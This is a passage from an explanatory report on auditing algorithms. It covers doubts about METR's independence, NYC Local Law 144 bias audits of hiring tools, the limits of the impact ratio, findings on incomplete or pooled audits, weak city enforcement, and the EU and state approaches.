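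Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its authority at will. The last objection seems the most serious. Social ties may bias METR's judgement, but it has published criticisms despite them, whereas an evaluator who loses access can't publish anything new. A bank supervisor is in a stronger position because the bank can't cancel its legal powers.

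Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself pays Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

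## What have audits required by law achieved?

A model's owner has little reason to invite an auditor if it expects a bad result, so some governments have made audits compulsory. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early months. The law covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

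The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer or employment agency to use an automated employment decision tool to screen people for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the company selling the tool has no duty to have it audited.

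The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not if it gives the score and an interview 50% each, even though the score then counts for more.

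### The impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

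Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. Local Law 144 doesn't require a ratio of at least 0.8, and the department confirms in its answers that an employer need not take any specific action whatever the audit finds. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency enforces them.

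The four-fifths rule also doesn't account for chance. A tool that treats men and women alike could easily select 50% of one sex and 40% of the other if there are 100 applicants of each, but almost certainly not if there are 1,000 of each. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

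Some tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This comparison can miss a large gap if the employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and they are 140 men and 60 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 6% / 14%, or 0.43.

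### Errors that the ratio does not count

The auditor can calculate an impact ratio without knowing whether any applicant was suited to the job, so the ratio doesn't show how many false positives and false negatives the tool produces, or whether its scores predict job performance. In this invented example, half the applicants of each sex could do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
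| **Could do the job well** | 500 | 500 |
| **Selected** | 400 | 400 |
| **Selected and could do the job well** | 350 | 200 |
| **Impact ratio** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **False negative rate** | 150 / 500 = 30% | 300 / 500 = 60% |
| **False discovery rate** | 50 / 400 = 12.5% | 200 / 400 = 50% |

The ratio is perfect, but the tool rejects capable women twice as often as capable men. For women, it does no better than random selection. In hiring, the errors that hurt applicants are false negatives, which are capable people who don't get an interview.

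A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair either. For example, more of the men may hold a licence that the job requires. To tell whether the tool is fair, an auditor needs to know how people performed at work, and the employer has this information only for those it hired. Their records would allow a partial check, but Local Law 144 doesn't require one.

### What employers published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and employers post their reports in different places. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and position. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according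 to an industry report, although the law may not cover much of that software.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. *Null Compliance*, by contrast, found that nearly all reported ratios were above 0.8 (96% of 386, according to the summary by Gerchick and colleagues). Both findings can be right, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two by sex, seven by race and fourteen for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one.

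Many of the reports were incomplete or wrong. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Some auditors had evidently used a group other than the most selected one as the basis for comparison.

The city's worked example has an error too. In its table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, but in its table by race and sex, it selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 women, or 172 of 395 in total. The first table has only 13 more Hispanic applicants than the second, so it can't have 32 more selections. The ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 in the first table, but the figures in the second give 0.84.

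### Missing, pooled and invented data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor reports how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. If the tool also rejected 300 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, it selected 420 of 1,300 women, or 32.3%, and the ratio falls to 0.65.

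Gerchick and colleagues used this idea to calculate how far each published ratio could be from the truth. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate would be between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group. For the women above, this gives 32.3% to 55.4%, and an impact ratio between 0.65 and 1.11 if the men's rate stays at 50%. A reader who knew how many of the 300 the tool had selected could narrow this range, but the city doesn't require employers to publish that number.

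Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits had far more unknown applicants than known ones. Among the audits that stated how many were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every unknown applicant belonged to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Employers can't use software to guess the missing race or sex, because the department forbids inferred data in these audits.

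A second problem is that auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one company, a ratio of 0.5, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at other companies. The pooled rates are 50% and 47.5%, so all the companies can publish a ratio of 0.95.

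Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audit reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens Bank, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, and the audits seemed to draw on the same analyses. This may be legal, but someone who applies to Pfizer can't tell how much of the data came from Pfizer.

The third problem is test data, which is data that did not come from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on test data when it has too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit. The department has set no standard for significance or for the test data, and asks only for an explanation. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. In a large sample, random scores produce ratios close to 1 whatever the real tool does, so that audit contained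 no information about the tool. This is the worst failure in the collection because the published table looks just like one based on real applicants.

### Employers that published nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The study doesn't establish whether most employers were breaking the law. If the students found no report from an employer, it may have been breaking the law, or it may not use a hiring tool, or may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have emailed its notice to applicants, or put its report where the students didn't find it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to explain the decision. The study's term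 for this is "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which may cost the employer far more than the fine. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and an employer would pay that much only if the city caught it and fined it for every day. Employers with poor results are therefore probably less likely to publish, which makes the published ratios look better than those of hiring tools in general.

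### One problem or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was not well prepared to find violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. She described its approach as "education-first" and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

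A New York State Comptroller audit of the department itself, published in December 2025, suggests one reason for the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

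The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The department had a formal procedure for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it made little use of either.

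These 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies that had published bias audits. The 17 possible violations therefore come from employers that had at least tried to comply, and the review couldn't show how many others should have published an audit but did not.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and did about a fifth of the audits whose reports Gerchick and colleagues collected. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate all 17 possible violations, to study why complaints are so rare, or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint.

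The department defended this by saying that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Limited resources are a fair reason, but the lack of evidence is a weak one. The department waits for complaints and its hotline loses most of them, so it would see little evidence even if many employers broke the law.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has since gained resources. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities, though most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*,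 from October, reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. He could enforce the city's law on automated employment decision tools much more than the department has so far. In August 2026, the department's web page on that law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered guidance and webinars from 2023.

### Who checks high-risk systems in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places the duty on the provider, usually the developer, rather than the employer. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. This is much broader than an impact ratio, but for many predictive models the act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself.

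| System | Who carries out the assessment | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiring tools, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits** | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| **Identifying people from their faces at a distance** | The provider, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| **Medical devices that need outside assessment under medical device law** | An outside body, as part of that assessment | 2 August 2028 |

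The outside body is normally one of the notified bodies described earlier. Providers of face identification systems may choose an outside assessment even if they follow the standards. If the system is for the police, a public authority does the assessment instead.

If a company sells the same hiring tool in New York and Paris, its New York customers will need an independent auditor, who may do little more than divide one selection rate by another. In Paris the company itself will have to examine the tool's data, accuracy and risks, but no outsider has to confirm its conclusions before the sale. The company will keep the detailed results for regulators, so a rejected applicant in Paris may see less than one in New York.

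Nobody can yet measure how well the European system works, because its main duties have not begun to apply.

### False assurance or a first step?

Critics fear that people will take weak audits as proof that a tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues give several examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. An employer that believes such a statement may stop looking for a problem it would otherwise have found.

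The argument for the law is that applicants previously saw no figures. The law has made public the selection rates for 116 uses of hiring tools, including many that look bad for the employer. It has also created work for auditors, who can learn from their mistakes. As *Null Compliance* points out, no law makes employers disclose the bias of their human reviewers, so applicants can learn more about a tool from even a poor audit than they can about the people it assists.

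There is no evidence that the law has changed whom employers hire. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The experiment with factories in Gujarat showed that compulsory audits can change behaviour, but the researchers assigned and paid the auditors, and the factories had to meet a legal limit on pollution. Under New York's law, the employer chooses the auditor, and the audit results don't have to meet any limit.

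The argument that the law is a first step is convincing only if improvements follow. Several of the ten changes that Gerchick and colleagues recommend would cost little. The city could require employers to register each audit before they use a tool, keep old audits online, and report selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex. Auditors could calculate the impact ratio at the cutoff score an employer actually uses. The city could also ban random test data, which would remove the least defensible reports without requiring it to settle harder questions about fairness.

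Two states have since taken a different approach, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it, though the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but no bias audits. Its courts may still consider an employer's tests for bias when someone sues for discrimination. This could encourage more honest testing than New York's law does, because an employer that relies on a test in court must expect the other side to ask where the data came from.
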